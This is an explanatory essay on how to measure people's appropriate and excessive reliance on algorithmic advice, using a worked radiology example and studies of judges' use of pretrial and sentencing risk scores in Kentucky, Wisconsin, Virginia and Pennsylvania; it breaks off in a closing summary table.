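Suppose two radiologists each judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases with the help of an algorithmic tool. Without the tool, each would be right in 850. The tool is right in 900, and its errors are independent of theirs. Each radiologist and the tool are both right in 765 cases and both wrong in 15. They disagree in the other 220, where the tool is right in 135 and the radiologist in 85.

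An indiscriminate reader follows the tool in 80% of disagreements, whether the tool is right or wrong. A selective reader follows it in 90% of the disagreements where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong, because she can often tell from the images or notes whether to trust the tool or her own judgment.

| Average per 1,000 cases | Indiscriminate reader | Selective reader |
|---|---|---|
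| Final decision matches the tool | 956 | 944 |
| Overrides that are right | 17 | 42.5 |
| Overrides that are wrong | 27 | 13.5 |
| Final decisions that are right | 890 | 929 |

The two readers have similar adherence rates, 95.6% and 94.4%, but the selective reader makes 39 more correct decisions than the indiscriminate reader. The selective reader does better than the tool alone, while the indiscriminate reader does worse. A supervisor who saw only the adherence rates would have no reason to prefer either reader.

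How often people follow a tool only sets limits on how accurate they can be. With 44 overrides, a reader could be right in anywhere from 856 cases (if every override is a mistake) to 944 (if every override is correct). The range can be much wider. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a tool that is right two thirds of the time and that people follow two thirds of the time, in which case their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

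The selective reader's decisions are also more informative than the indiscriminate reader's. When the selective reader overrides the tool, she is right 76% of the time, so a colleague who wants the correct answer should follow her decision. The indiscriminate reader is right in only 39% of her overrides, so the colleague should stay with the tool. A colleague who already has the tool's recommendations would get 29 more answers right per 1,000 cases by also seeing the selective reader's decisions, but no more by seeing the indiscriminate reader's.

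### Judgments overturned and judgments rescued

Researchers can learn more about reliance by recording each person's judgment before showing them the advice. Only cases where the two differ are useful because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers can't infer reliance when the first judgment and the advice are the same.

One measure is how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgment. Another is how often right advice corrects a wrong one. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives a formula for the second, called relative AI reliance. It also gives one for relative self-reliance, the share of correct first judgments that people keep despite wrong advice, which is one minus the first measure. Wrong advice overturns 80% of the indiscriminate reader's correct first judgments, and right advice corrects 80% of her wrong ones. For the selective reader, the figures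 are 50% and 90%. Equal rates suggest that a person can't tell good advice from bad.

Combining the two rates can hide a lack of improvement in how often people correct wrong advice. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, adding explanations to the advice increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

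Studies also define "over-reliance" differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half used an older definition, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice, even when the person was already wrong before seeing it. Someone who often errs without the tool could therefore score high on over-reliance even if the tool never changed her mind.

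When people give a probability instead of a yes or no, researchers can measure how far they move. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), calculate the influence of a score as:

Influence = (final estimate − first estimate) / (tool's estimate − first estimate)

A judge who raises her estimate from 30% to 45% after seeing a score of 60% has an influence of 0.5, so she gave her own view and the tool's equal weight. The ratio becomes unstable when her first estimate is close to the tool's, so Green and Chen left out cases where the two differed by less than 5 points. Influence, like adherence, measures how much people relied on the tool but not whether they should have.

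### Distance from the best possible combination

Even the share of correct judgments overturned doesn't measure over-reliance as defined earlier, because a sensible person will sometimes follow advice that turns out to be wrong. If the radiologists knew nothing about a case except their own answer and the tool's conflicting one, they would do best to follow the tool every time, which would make them right in 900 cases. But they would also overturn all 85 of their correct judgments in the disagreements, the worst possible result on that measure.

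Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that judging reliance by outcomes leads to contradictions of this kind. The indiscriminate reader, for example, does worse than the tool, which suggests she should follow it more. But 68 of her errors come from following wrong advice and only 27 from rejecting right advice, which suggests she should follow it less.

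Their solution is to compare people with a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first judgment and the recommendation. She also knows how often each is right in cases of that kind, and she chooses whichever is more likely to be right. Four scores are needed:

- R₀, the baseline, is the better result of always following the tool and always following the person.
- R, the benchmark, is the rational decision-maker's result.
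- Rᵐ is the best result possible for someone who follows the tool in the same share of disagreements as the real person.
- B is the real person's result.

The shortfall from the benchmark then has two parts:

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the tool too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

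Suppose the notes mention an old scar in 64 of the 220 disagreements, and the radiologist's first judgment is right in 56 of those. The tool is right in 127 of the other 156. A rational radiologist would keep her own judgment in the scar cases and follow the tool in the rest. She would be right in 948 cases, including the 765 in which she and the tool were both right from the start. She would follow the tool in 71% of disagreements, which Guo and colleagues call the appropriate reliance level. They count anything above it as over-reliance.

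| | Indiscriminate reader | Selective reader |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which she follows the tool | 176 | 164 |
| Best possible result at that rate (Rᵐ) | 933 | 942 |
| Actual result (B) | 890 | 929 |
| Correct decisions lost by following the tool too often | 15 | 6 |
| Correct decisions lost by following it in the wrong cases | 43 | 13 |

The baseline is 900 correct decisions, so an ideal combination would gain 48. Divided by 48, the indiscriminate reader's reliance loss is 0.31 and her discrimination loss is 0.90. The two add up to more than 1 because she does worse than the baseline.

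She over-relies by this definition, but telling her to follow the tool less would do harm. If she cut her rate to 71% and still chose at random when to follow it, she would be right in only about 885 cases. Following the tool every time would raise her result to 900, but to do better than that she would have to learn to notice the scars. Schoeffer points out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that following advice blindly can improve accuracy without improving anyone's ability to recognise bad advice.

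Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance far more. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone, so the experiment had little chance of finding complementarity.

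The third was the rearrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues. Participants who made a prediction before seeing the tool's estimate gave final predictions closer to that estimate than participants who saw it immediately. Guo and colleagues found that those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Making a first judgment seems to have helped them choose how much to rely on the tool, but not when to rely on it.

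The benchmark is hard to estimate because almost every real case is unique. Estimates are too high if researchers treat each outcome as predictable from the details of that one case, because this includes hindsight, and too low if they group similar cases. Guo and colleagues used the first method and checked their conclusions with the second.

Another problem is that people may have private information that the researchers' data do not include, as *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) warns. If nobody had recorded the scars, the estimated benchmark would be 900, and the selective reader would appear to beat the best possible result. A score above the benchmark is therefore a useful sign that someone has information missing from the data.

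A later paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), measures how much useful information the decisions themselves contain. It reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. Decisions made with the AI's help contained only about 30%, so participants failed to use much of the information in the AI's predictions. With chest X-rays, by contrast, radiologists' reports and AI models each contained useful information that the other lacked.

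### Choosing a study design

The two readers would look different in each of the four main kinds of study, described below from the weakest evidence of over-reliance to the strongest.

| Design | Indiscriminate reader | Selective reader |
|---|---|---|
| Log of overrides | Matches the tool in 95.6% of cases | Matches it in 94.4% |
| Judgment before and after advice | 80% of correct judgments overturned, 80% of wrong ones rescued | 50% overturned, 90% rescued |
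| Score shown at random | 40 more correct decisions per 1,000 than without it | 79 more |
| Wrong advice planted in 100 cases | Right in 17, compared with 85 without advice | Right in 42.5 |

**Logs of overrides** cost little and cover real decisions. Frequent overrides show that people aren't following the tool blindly, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, concludes that the evidence so far does not suggest over-reliance. But a log doesn't record what anyone would have decided without the tool. The indiscriminate reader matched the tool in 956 cases, but in 780 of them she already agreed with it. A hospital that later learns the correct diagnoses can also calculate how many overrides were right, though a court can't do this for the people it detains.

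**Asking for a judgment before and after the advice** shows what people thought before they saw it, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this design. But asking for a first judgment changes how people work. A radiologist who normally looks at the software's marks first, and skips the notes if nothing seems wrong, now has to examine the case herself. Researchers could then miss over-reliance caused by inattention or by stopping the search for evidence too early.

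A person's first estimate may be influenced by the tool's estimates for earlier cases. Green and Chen asked members of the public to predict pretrial misconduct and scored their accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect. People who never saw the tool's estimates averaged 0.750. Those who saw them after making their own averaged 0.772 on their first estimates and 0.782 on their final ones. Their first estimates improved over the 40 cases, apparently because they had learned from the tool's earlier estimates. Comparing each person's first and final estimates would show an improvement of only 0.010, while the full difference from people without the tool was 0.032.

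**Showing the score at random** requires no first judgment. Researchers compare cases decided with the score to cases decided without it, and the difference is the effect of providing it. This is the best way to find out whether a tool improves real decisions, but it gives only the net result. The indiscriminate reader's gain of 40, for example, comes from 108 wrong judgments corrected and 68 correct ones overturned, but a tool that led to 40 corrections and no overturned judgments would produce the same figure.

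If the correct answer in every case eventually becomes known, researchers can separate the two effects by looking at the cases where the tool was wrong. In those 100 cases, the indiscriminate reader's accuracy falls from 85% to 17%. But a tool that is wrong one time in ten produces few such cases, so the trial must be large.

Researchers can measure over-reliance by planting wrong advice. They take cases with known answers and randomly give people right advice, wrong advice or none. Skitka's experiment with a fallible automated aid used a similar design. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared clinicians who saw good or poor advice with unaided clinicians. Clinicians' alignment with the advice did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which suggests that they had trouble distinguishing the two.

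Experiments that plant wrong advice have to use past cases, because it would be unethical to mislead someone deciding about a live patient or defendant. A hospital can use old scans whose diagnoses it now knows, but a court can use only cases where it released the defendant, because it can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Participants who notice several planted errors may become more suspicious of the tool than they would be at work. Participants also don't risk a lawsuit or a lost election when they override the tool, so the experiment can miss the effect of penalties for deviating from its advice.

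Most laboratory studies are further removed from practice because they use members of the public. Only 2 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review included experts. Participants may also have little reason to try hard. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of online workers. Of the 88 that described how they paid participants, 41 mentioned a basic payment but no bonus. Participants who earn the same whatever they answer may follow advice just to finish sooner.

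### When the trial changes the judge's response

Researchers who show judges risk scores in randomly chosen cases must decide what share of each judge's cases will include one. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this share can change how the judge responds to the scores. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently may ignore a score that she gets in only half her cases, but start using it once she gets it in every case. This would violate the usual assumption that her decision in one case doesn't depend on whether she saw scores in others.

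In Raji and Liu's simplest model, the probability that a judge follows a recommendation she would otherwise have rejected is b + a × s, where s is the share of her cases so far that had a score, b is her baseline responsiveness and a is the effect of exposure. Raji and Liu compare two trials, each with two similar judges and scores in half of all cases. In the formulas, ρ is how much more often the tool recommends detention than the judges would choose it on their own.

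| Who sees the scores | Expected effect on detention | With ρ = 10 points, b = 0.2, a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge, in half of her cases | ρ(b + a/2) | 4 points |
| One judge in every case, the other in none | ρ(b + a) | 6 points |

If a court gave every judge a score in every case, the detention rate would rise by 6 percentage points. The trial, which gave each judge scores in only some cases, would have understated this effect by a third.

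Splitting each judge's cases can also overstate the effect of full use. Judges may have a limited capacity to act on high-risk scores, and respond less as they see more of them. They may also lose trust in the tool as they see it make mistakes, though only if they learn the outcomes.

The Dane County trial followed a single judge, who saw the score only in even-numbered cases. Imai and colleagues tested whether scores in some cases affected decisions in others and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test changed which cases had scores but kept the share of cases with scores the same, so it could not detect an effect of that share.

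Using the trial's data, Raji and Liu simulated what would happen if several judges saw different shares of scores. The estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges behaved as the model assumed, so these figures show how large the error could be but not how real judges respond. Green and Chen's results suggest another problem. If a judge applies what she learns from the scores to cases where she sees none, the tool also influences the comparison cases, and the trial will underestimate its effect.

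A better trial would randomly vary the share of cases in which each judge sees a risk score, such as none, a third, two thirds or all. Researchers could then check whether judges who see more scores respond to each one differently. The trial would need many judges, because a difference between only two might mean that one is stricter. It would also have to run long enough to detect changes in how judges respond to the scores with repeated use.

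## What judges do with risk scores in bail and sentencing

Courts rarely let researchers choose which judges see a risk score, so most evidence about real judges comes from changes in the law and from cutoffs in scoring systems. The clearest example is Kentucky, where judges began in 2011 to receive a recommendation based on a score they already had.

### A recommendation added to an existing score

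Kentucky judges usually set bail by telephone. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decides in a few minutes. The defendant isn't on the line, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charge. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studies about 131,000 of these decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. During that time officers used the same 12-question checklist to score each defendant from 0 to 24. They told the judge only the risk level, which was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

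A law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail, or "lenient bail", for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". About 90% of cases qualified for lenient bail, but before the law, judges had granted it in less than a third of them. Defendants who cannot pay money bail may be held in jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

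After the law, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom little changed. The rise was between 10 and 20 points at every risk score from 0 to 13.

Some of the change may have come from the risk levels rather than the recommendation, because the law also required officers to mention the level, which had been optional. Albright separates the two effects by comparing defendants on either side of a cutoff. Defendants who score 13 are about as risky as those who score 14, but after the law only those who scored 13 came with a recommendation.

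| Gap in lenient bail between neighbouring scores | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (moderate) and 14 (high) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| 5 (low) and 6 (moderate) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The first row compares defendants who differ in label as well as recommendation, and those who scored 14 were also more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so subtracting the earlier gap removes their effect and leaves 6.2 points. In the second row, the recommendation is the same for scores of 5 and 6, so only the label can produce a gap. The gap before the law was 80% of the gap after it, which implies that judges already considered the label in about 80% of cases. Albright uses this figure to remove the effect of newly mentioned labels, which leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation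 itself. Since 16% of defendants who scored 14 received lenient bail, this is a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

The estimate relies on less than three months of cases from before the law, so the earlier gaps are imprecise. But Albright found a similar result among people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the checklist's risk factors. Judges hardly need a label to see that these people are low risk, yet the share given lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

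Before the law, judges required money from about a third of these apparently harmless defendants, and the recommendation reversed nearly half of those decisions. It may have led judges to set aside something worrying they had heard on the phone, or it may have only stopped them from requiring money out of habit, in which case nothing useful was lost. Albright's study can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures bail decisions but not what defendants did afterwards.

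It also doesn't show blind deference. Even after the law, judges required money from about 54% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, for whom it recommended lenient bail, down from 69% before. The recommendation didn't make their decisions easier to predict, because they were now split almost evenly. Evenly split decisions can carry more information about each case than decisions that usually go the same way, although the split may only reflect which judge took the call.

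### Protection from blame and other explanations

Albright explains the change with a model in which a judge weighs two costs to her reputation. If she requires money, the defendant may stay in jail, which has some cost to her. If she doesn't, he may commit misconduct, and her leniency will look like a mistake. She requires money when

Pr(detained) × c(detained) < Pr(misconduct) × c(misconduct after lenient bail)

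Suppose a judge counts jailing a defendant as a loss of 1 and misconduct by him as a loss of 3. Money bail would keep him in jail half the time, and she estimates his chance of misconduct at 20%. Her expected loss is 0.5 if she requires money and 0.6 if she grants lenient bail, so she requires money. If a recommendation for lenient bail lets her share the blame for misconduct, and so reduces that loss from 3 to 2, her expected loss from lenient bail falls to 0.4 and she grants it, although she still estimates his risk at 20%.

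The model correctly predicts no change for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, and more lenient bail for everyone else. If recommendations worked only by telling judges about risk, Kentucky's should have had no effect, because judges already knew the risk level. As Albright told McKay, after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

Other explanations fit the same pattern. The recommendation was part of a statute, so a judge may have followed it because she thought lawmakers were entitled to decide how many unnecessary detentions the state should accept, rather than to protect herself. Having to give a reason may also have discouraged some judges from overriding the recommendation, even though a few words were enough. In another version of the abstract, Albright doesn't mention liability and says only that recommendations may have changed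 "the cost of certain decisions".

Kentucky's law also never recommended detention, so Albright could not measure what happens when a judge wants to release someone against a recommendation to detain. She does cite an example of the pressure against such releases. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

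Albright cites a study of immigration detention in which David Hausman found that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement released half as many people after its risk assessment tool stopped recommending release. But the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the drop may have had more than one cause.

### Kentucky's effects fade

Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), used more than a million criminal cases and found a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in pretrial release. The gap may exist because some defendants pay money bail and are released anyway. For example, if 15 more defendants in every 100 avoid money bail, but 10 of them would have paid it, only 5 more people go home.

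Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Both are expected to rise when more people are released, so the increases don't show that judges ignored what they knew about particular defendants. To show that, Stevenson would have needed to find that the additional people released were riskier than others with the same scores, in ways the judges had noticed.

Over time, judges returned to their previous habits. This is hard to explain if the law protected them from blame, because they could still cite it. Judges may have discovered that the public blamed them anyway, or they may have paid attention to the recommendation at first only because it was new. By the end, Kentucky judges were under-using the recommendations more than over-relying on them. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

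*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019), as summarised in Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), found that Kentucky judges overrode recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which widened the racial gap. Stevenson, by contrast, found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for differing regional trends.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Albright studied bail decisions and Stevenson studied who stayed in jail. Geography could also matter. If judges in mostly white counties responded more to the law, the statewide racial gap would widen even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. But geography would not explain why a judge treats similar Black and white defendants differently. The judge might have private information that happens to differ by race, or might be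 relying on a stereotype. Either could produce the same overrides, and neither study could observe the judge's reasoning.

### One judge in Dane County

The Dane County trial avoids many of these difficulties because it randomly assigned whether the judge received the PSA in each case. Imai and colleagues analysed its early data and found that providing the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. They also found hints that it made her more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky.

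Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether the judge made better decisions with the PSA than without it, and whether the PSA alone would have done better. The first comparison is possible even though outcomes are observed only for released defendants, as these invented figures show.

| Per 1,000 cases | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Given a signature bond | 700 | 720 |
| Given a signature bond and did well | 580 | 595 |
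| Given a signature bond and failed | 120 | 125 |

Suppose that 800 people in each group would do well on a signature bond. The judge then needlessly requires cash from 220 of them without the PSA and from 205 with it. The true number might be 750 or 850 rather than 800, but because cases were assigned at random, it should be about the same in both groups, and the difference is always 15. In this example, the PSA prevents 15 needless demands for cash and adds 5 failures, so the judge makes 10 fewer errors.

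Selective outcomes do matter for judging the PSA alone, because it would have given signature bonds to some defendants from whom the judge required cash. How those defendants would have behaved on signature bonds is unknown, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for the PSA's performance.

One study found that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk assessment, didn't make a judge's decisions more accurate. Following its recommendations automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, whether or not the judge saw the PSA. The PSA also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones.

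This is almost the reverse of the result in the mid-Atlantic city, where the tool outperformed about 90% of judges. One reason may be that the Dane County judge heard from lawyers in court, while most of the others worked from a short report. Another is that the comparison in the mid-Atlantic city held the release rate constant, while the one in Dane County did not. Without that control, a tool that recommends cash bail too often can do worse than a lenient judge even if it ranks defendants equally well.

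The trial found no sign that the judge's decisions became less accurate, as they should have if she had abandoned good evidence to follow bad recommendations. But this result is an average, and gains in some cases could have offset losses in others. And as Raji and Liu argue, a judge who sees the score in only half her cases may give it less weight than if she saw it in all of them.

### Members of the public in the judge's place

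Online experiments give researchers far more control over what people see. In another experiment on predicting pretrial misconduct, Green and Chen tested whether members of the public respond to a tool the same way for Black and white defendants. Participants read short profiles, with or without a risk score.

Participants who saw the tool's prediction still did worse than the tool alone. They couldn't tell how accurate they were, and those who were more confident tended to perform worse. Their ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its real accuracy. When the tool's estimate was higher than their own, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was Black. They were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the tool did if the defendant was Black.

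Green and Chen's participants used the scores selectively, which made their predictions less fair. The pattern resembles the racial one in Kentucky, but the participants were not judges. They had no legal training, no experience seeing which defendants come back to court, no lawyers to point out what the profile left out, and nothing to lose from a mistake. Judges might be less biased because they have a professional duty to treat defendants alike, or more biased because they make hundreds of quick decisions under pressure.

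The short defendant profiles in these experiments are the greatest limitation for studying whether risk scores lead judges to ignore their own knowledge, because someone who has read only a few lines about a defendant has almost no private information to ignore. Such an experiment can show that people combine a score badly with the facts in front of them, but it can't measure the information lost when a judge ignores what she learned in court.

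### Virginia's sentencing scores

A judge may have good reasons to give a lenient sentence to someone who is likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that such reasons strongly affected how Virginia's judges used the state's two risk assessment tools.

They first compared people whose scores fell just above or just below a cutoff. These people pose nearly the same risk, so a sharp difference in their sentences must come mainly from the change in recommendation.

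| Effect of falling just on the side that triggers the recommendation | Chance of incarceration | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent offence, alternative to incarceration recommended | 6 points lower | about 23% shorter |
| Sex offence, top of the sentencing range raised | 6 points higher | 34% longer |

A single point on a worksheet could cut a 12-month sentence to about nine months. McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts this kind of jump when a recommendation changes what a judge wants to do. Even so, fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for an alternative received one.

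An older study gives even more direct evidence that judges follow official recommendations. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), whose work Albright summarises, looked at arithmetic mistakes on the worksheets used to calculate recommended sentences under sentencing guidelines. When a mistake made the recommended sentence too high or too low, the actual sentence moved in the same direction, even though the mistake contained no true information about the offender. But the worksheets are usually right, so a judge who had no reason to suspect an error wasn't necessarily over-relying on them.

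Stevenson and Doleac next measured the overall effect of the instruments by comparing sentences before and after their introduction, for people who were eligible for an assessment and people who were not. For nonviolent offenders, neither the share incarcerated nor the average sentence changed. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, and the two effects cancelled out.

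If the scores had helped judges choose whom to imprison, reoffending should have fallen, since the same amount of prison time now went to riskier people. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. They considered three reasons:

- Prison might make high-risk people more likely to offend later, which would cancel the benefit of locking them up. The data didn't support this, because incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.
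- The scores might predict poorly. Even the best instrument the researchers could build explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, though it could still separate many higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.
- Judges might have been pursuing other aims, and the treatment of young defendants suggests that they were.

Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young people get high scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points and their sentence length by 12%, relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%, so judges' discretion prevented about three quarters of the change.

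These overrides were deliberate, but they didn't rest on private information about risk. The formula already included the defendant's age, and the judges disagreed about what to do with it. A study that measured only reoffending would count their leniency as prediction errors. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that, for this reason, earlier research may have overestimated judges' mistakes.

Virginia designed the sex-offender instrument only to lengthen sentences, but it led to shorter sentences for sex offenders on average. Many of the judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than imprisoning someone who would not have. A low score may have protected them from blame for being lenient. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender whose crimes featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. Albright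 proposes the same explanation for Kentucky, but in Virginia the low score also gave judges new information, so it is harder to tell whether they were lenient because they were protected from blame or because they had learned something about the offender's risk.

The scores had no clear effect on the racial gap in sentences statewide, although the estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants compared with white ones. The gap widened in the courts where the scores influenced judges most. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges there were also more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score.

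The scores' influence declined over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges didn't find them useful. The abstract of their paper, published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in 2024, still includes this finding. Virginia's judges still use the instrument, though. In fiscal year 2025, they gave an alternative to about half of the people for whom it recommended one.

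COMPAS may have had a larger effect in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* finds that people with low COMPAS scores were much less likely to be confined than similar people sentenced before the county used the tool, while people with high scores were much more likely to be confined. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the racial gap grew because the scores differed by race. The judges clearly responded to the scores, but they may have been learning from this new information rather than deferring to it. Other changes in the county over the same period could also have contributed to the shift in confinement.

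### The same score for a rich and a poor defendant

No two defendants in court are identical, but a written experiment can change one fact and keep the rest of the case the same. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan ran such an experiment with 340 judges. Each judge read a sentencing case in which the defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and some also saw a risk assessment.

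The same assessment made judges less likely to choose incarceration for the affluent defendant and more likely to choose it for the poor one. If judges had deferred to the tool, their decisions would have moved in the same direction for both defendants. Albright cites the experiment as evidence that people respond to algorithms differently depending on the defendant's circumstances.

One possible explanation is that the assessment changed how judges interpreted poverty. They may have seen a hard life as a reason for mercy when they had no assessment, but as a reason to expect another crime when they had one. If so, judges still used their own evidence, but a colleague would need to know whether a judge had seen the assessment to interpret her sentence.

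The experiment measures hypothetical sentences, so there is no later record of offending to show whether the assessment made the decisions better or worse at preventing crime. It does provide evidence about fairness, because the same information had opposite effects on the sentences of richer and poorer defendants.

### Judges and lawyers who ignore the tool

Some judges hardly look at the score. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges, along with probation officers and state sentencing commission staff, about a risk instrument that Pennsylvania courts began using in July 2020. Most of the judges ignored it, calling it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". The commission's early analysis found that the instrument had no effect on sentencing.

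Pruss blames the judges' rejection of the instrument on how the state introduced it, not on fear or distrust of algorithms. Even strong supporters of risk assessment disliked this instrument. Counties differed in how often judges ordered presentence reports, which describe an offender's background, and the commission had explained the instrument poorly. After years of public criticism, the commission had also removed most of what the instrument displayed. An early version showed judges the risk score and how it compared with other people's. The final version printed "Additional Information" for both low- and high-risk offenders and "NA" for everyone else.

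A judge who saw "Additional Information" therefore couldn't tell whether the offender was unusually safe or unusually dangerous. The label was a recommendation to find out more, usually by ordering a presentence report. Most tools could lead judges to stop looking for evidence too early, but this one was meant to make them look for more. Judges ignored it, so it had neither effect. They under-used the tool, but they may not have missed much, because it showed them so little.

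Only 17% of the 86 judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview, and she thinks those who did were probably more familiar with risk tools than most. If so, the judges who declined may have used the tool even less.

Attitudes elsewhere are more mixed. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) examines why decision-makers often fail to use risk tools consistently. Their research in Virginia found that judges were sharply divided in their opinions of risk assessment and in how they used it. Sino Esthappan interviewed bail judges and found that few adopted or rejected the scores wholesale, as reported by techyes. Judges who use a score to decide minor cases but set it aside in serious ones may look balanced in a count of overrides, even if they over-rely on it in every minor case.

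Lawyers can be just as reluctant to use algorithmic predictions. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (2026), Abrams, Collopy and colleagues gave public defenders software that predicted a client's likely sentence. The lawyers had said they were interested, and in a test the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But the lawyers used it so little that the researchers couldn't measure any effect on sentences.

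Some of the lawyers distrusted the software because it lacked information they had. They had good reason to adjust its predictions for that information but little reason to ignore them, since the software was more accurate even without it. The lawyers also didn't want to change how they worked, doubted that the software would help, and had ethical concerns about its design. None of them faced the public blame that falls on a judge who frees the wrong person. Their experience shows that an accurate tool can fail because people give their private information too much weight, which is the opposite of over-reliance.

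### What courts must be told about COMPAS

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge may use a risk score whose formula is secret. A court had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after receiving a presentence report that included high COMPAS scores. He argued that relying on the scores violated his right to due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS would not reveal how it weighed the factors.

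The court upheld the sentence but limited the use of the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, though she may consider a low score when choosing an alternative to prison. She must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must warn her that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
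- the scores describe groups of offenders and can't identify a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- its developers intended it for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

Because the warnings are the same in every report, they may make a judge more cautious about relying on the tool, but they can't help her recognise the cases where it is wrong. In Guo and colleagues' terms, they might reduce reliance loss but not discrimination loss. They also don't identify which facts the score already reflects, so she can't easily avoid counting a long criminal record twice.

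The requirement to give independent reasons is also easy to satisfy. Most case files contain something that would justify a longer sentence, and a judge swayed by a score can sincerely cite it. Her written reasons would look the same whether or not the score had changed her mind. None of the studies of judges described above tested whether warnings or written reasons change sentences.

Constitutional arguments about risk scores go beyond this case. Brenner, Gersen and colleagues (2020), in *Constitutional Dimensions of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, examine due process and equal protection challenges and suggest changes to make the tools more accurate and accountable.

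### The loss that no study isolates

None of these studies isolates the harm done when a judge disregards good private information to follow a tool. Most find that judges use the tools selectively or under-use them.

| Evidence | How people used the tool | What was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, Albright | Selective use, with a clear effect of the recommendation itself | Money bail, but not detention or misconduct |
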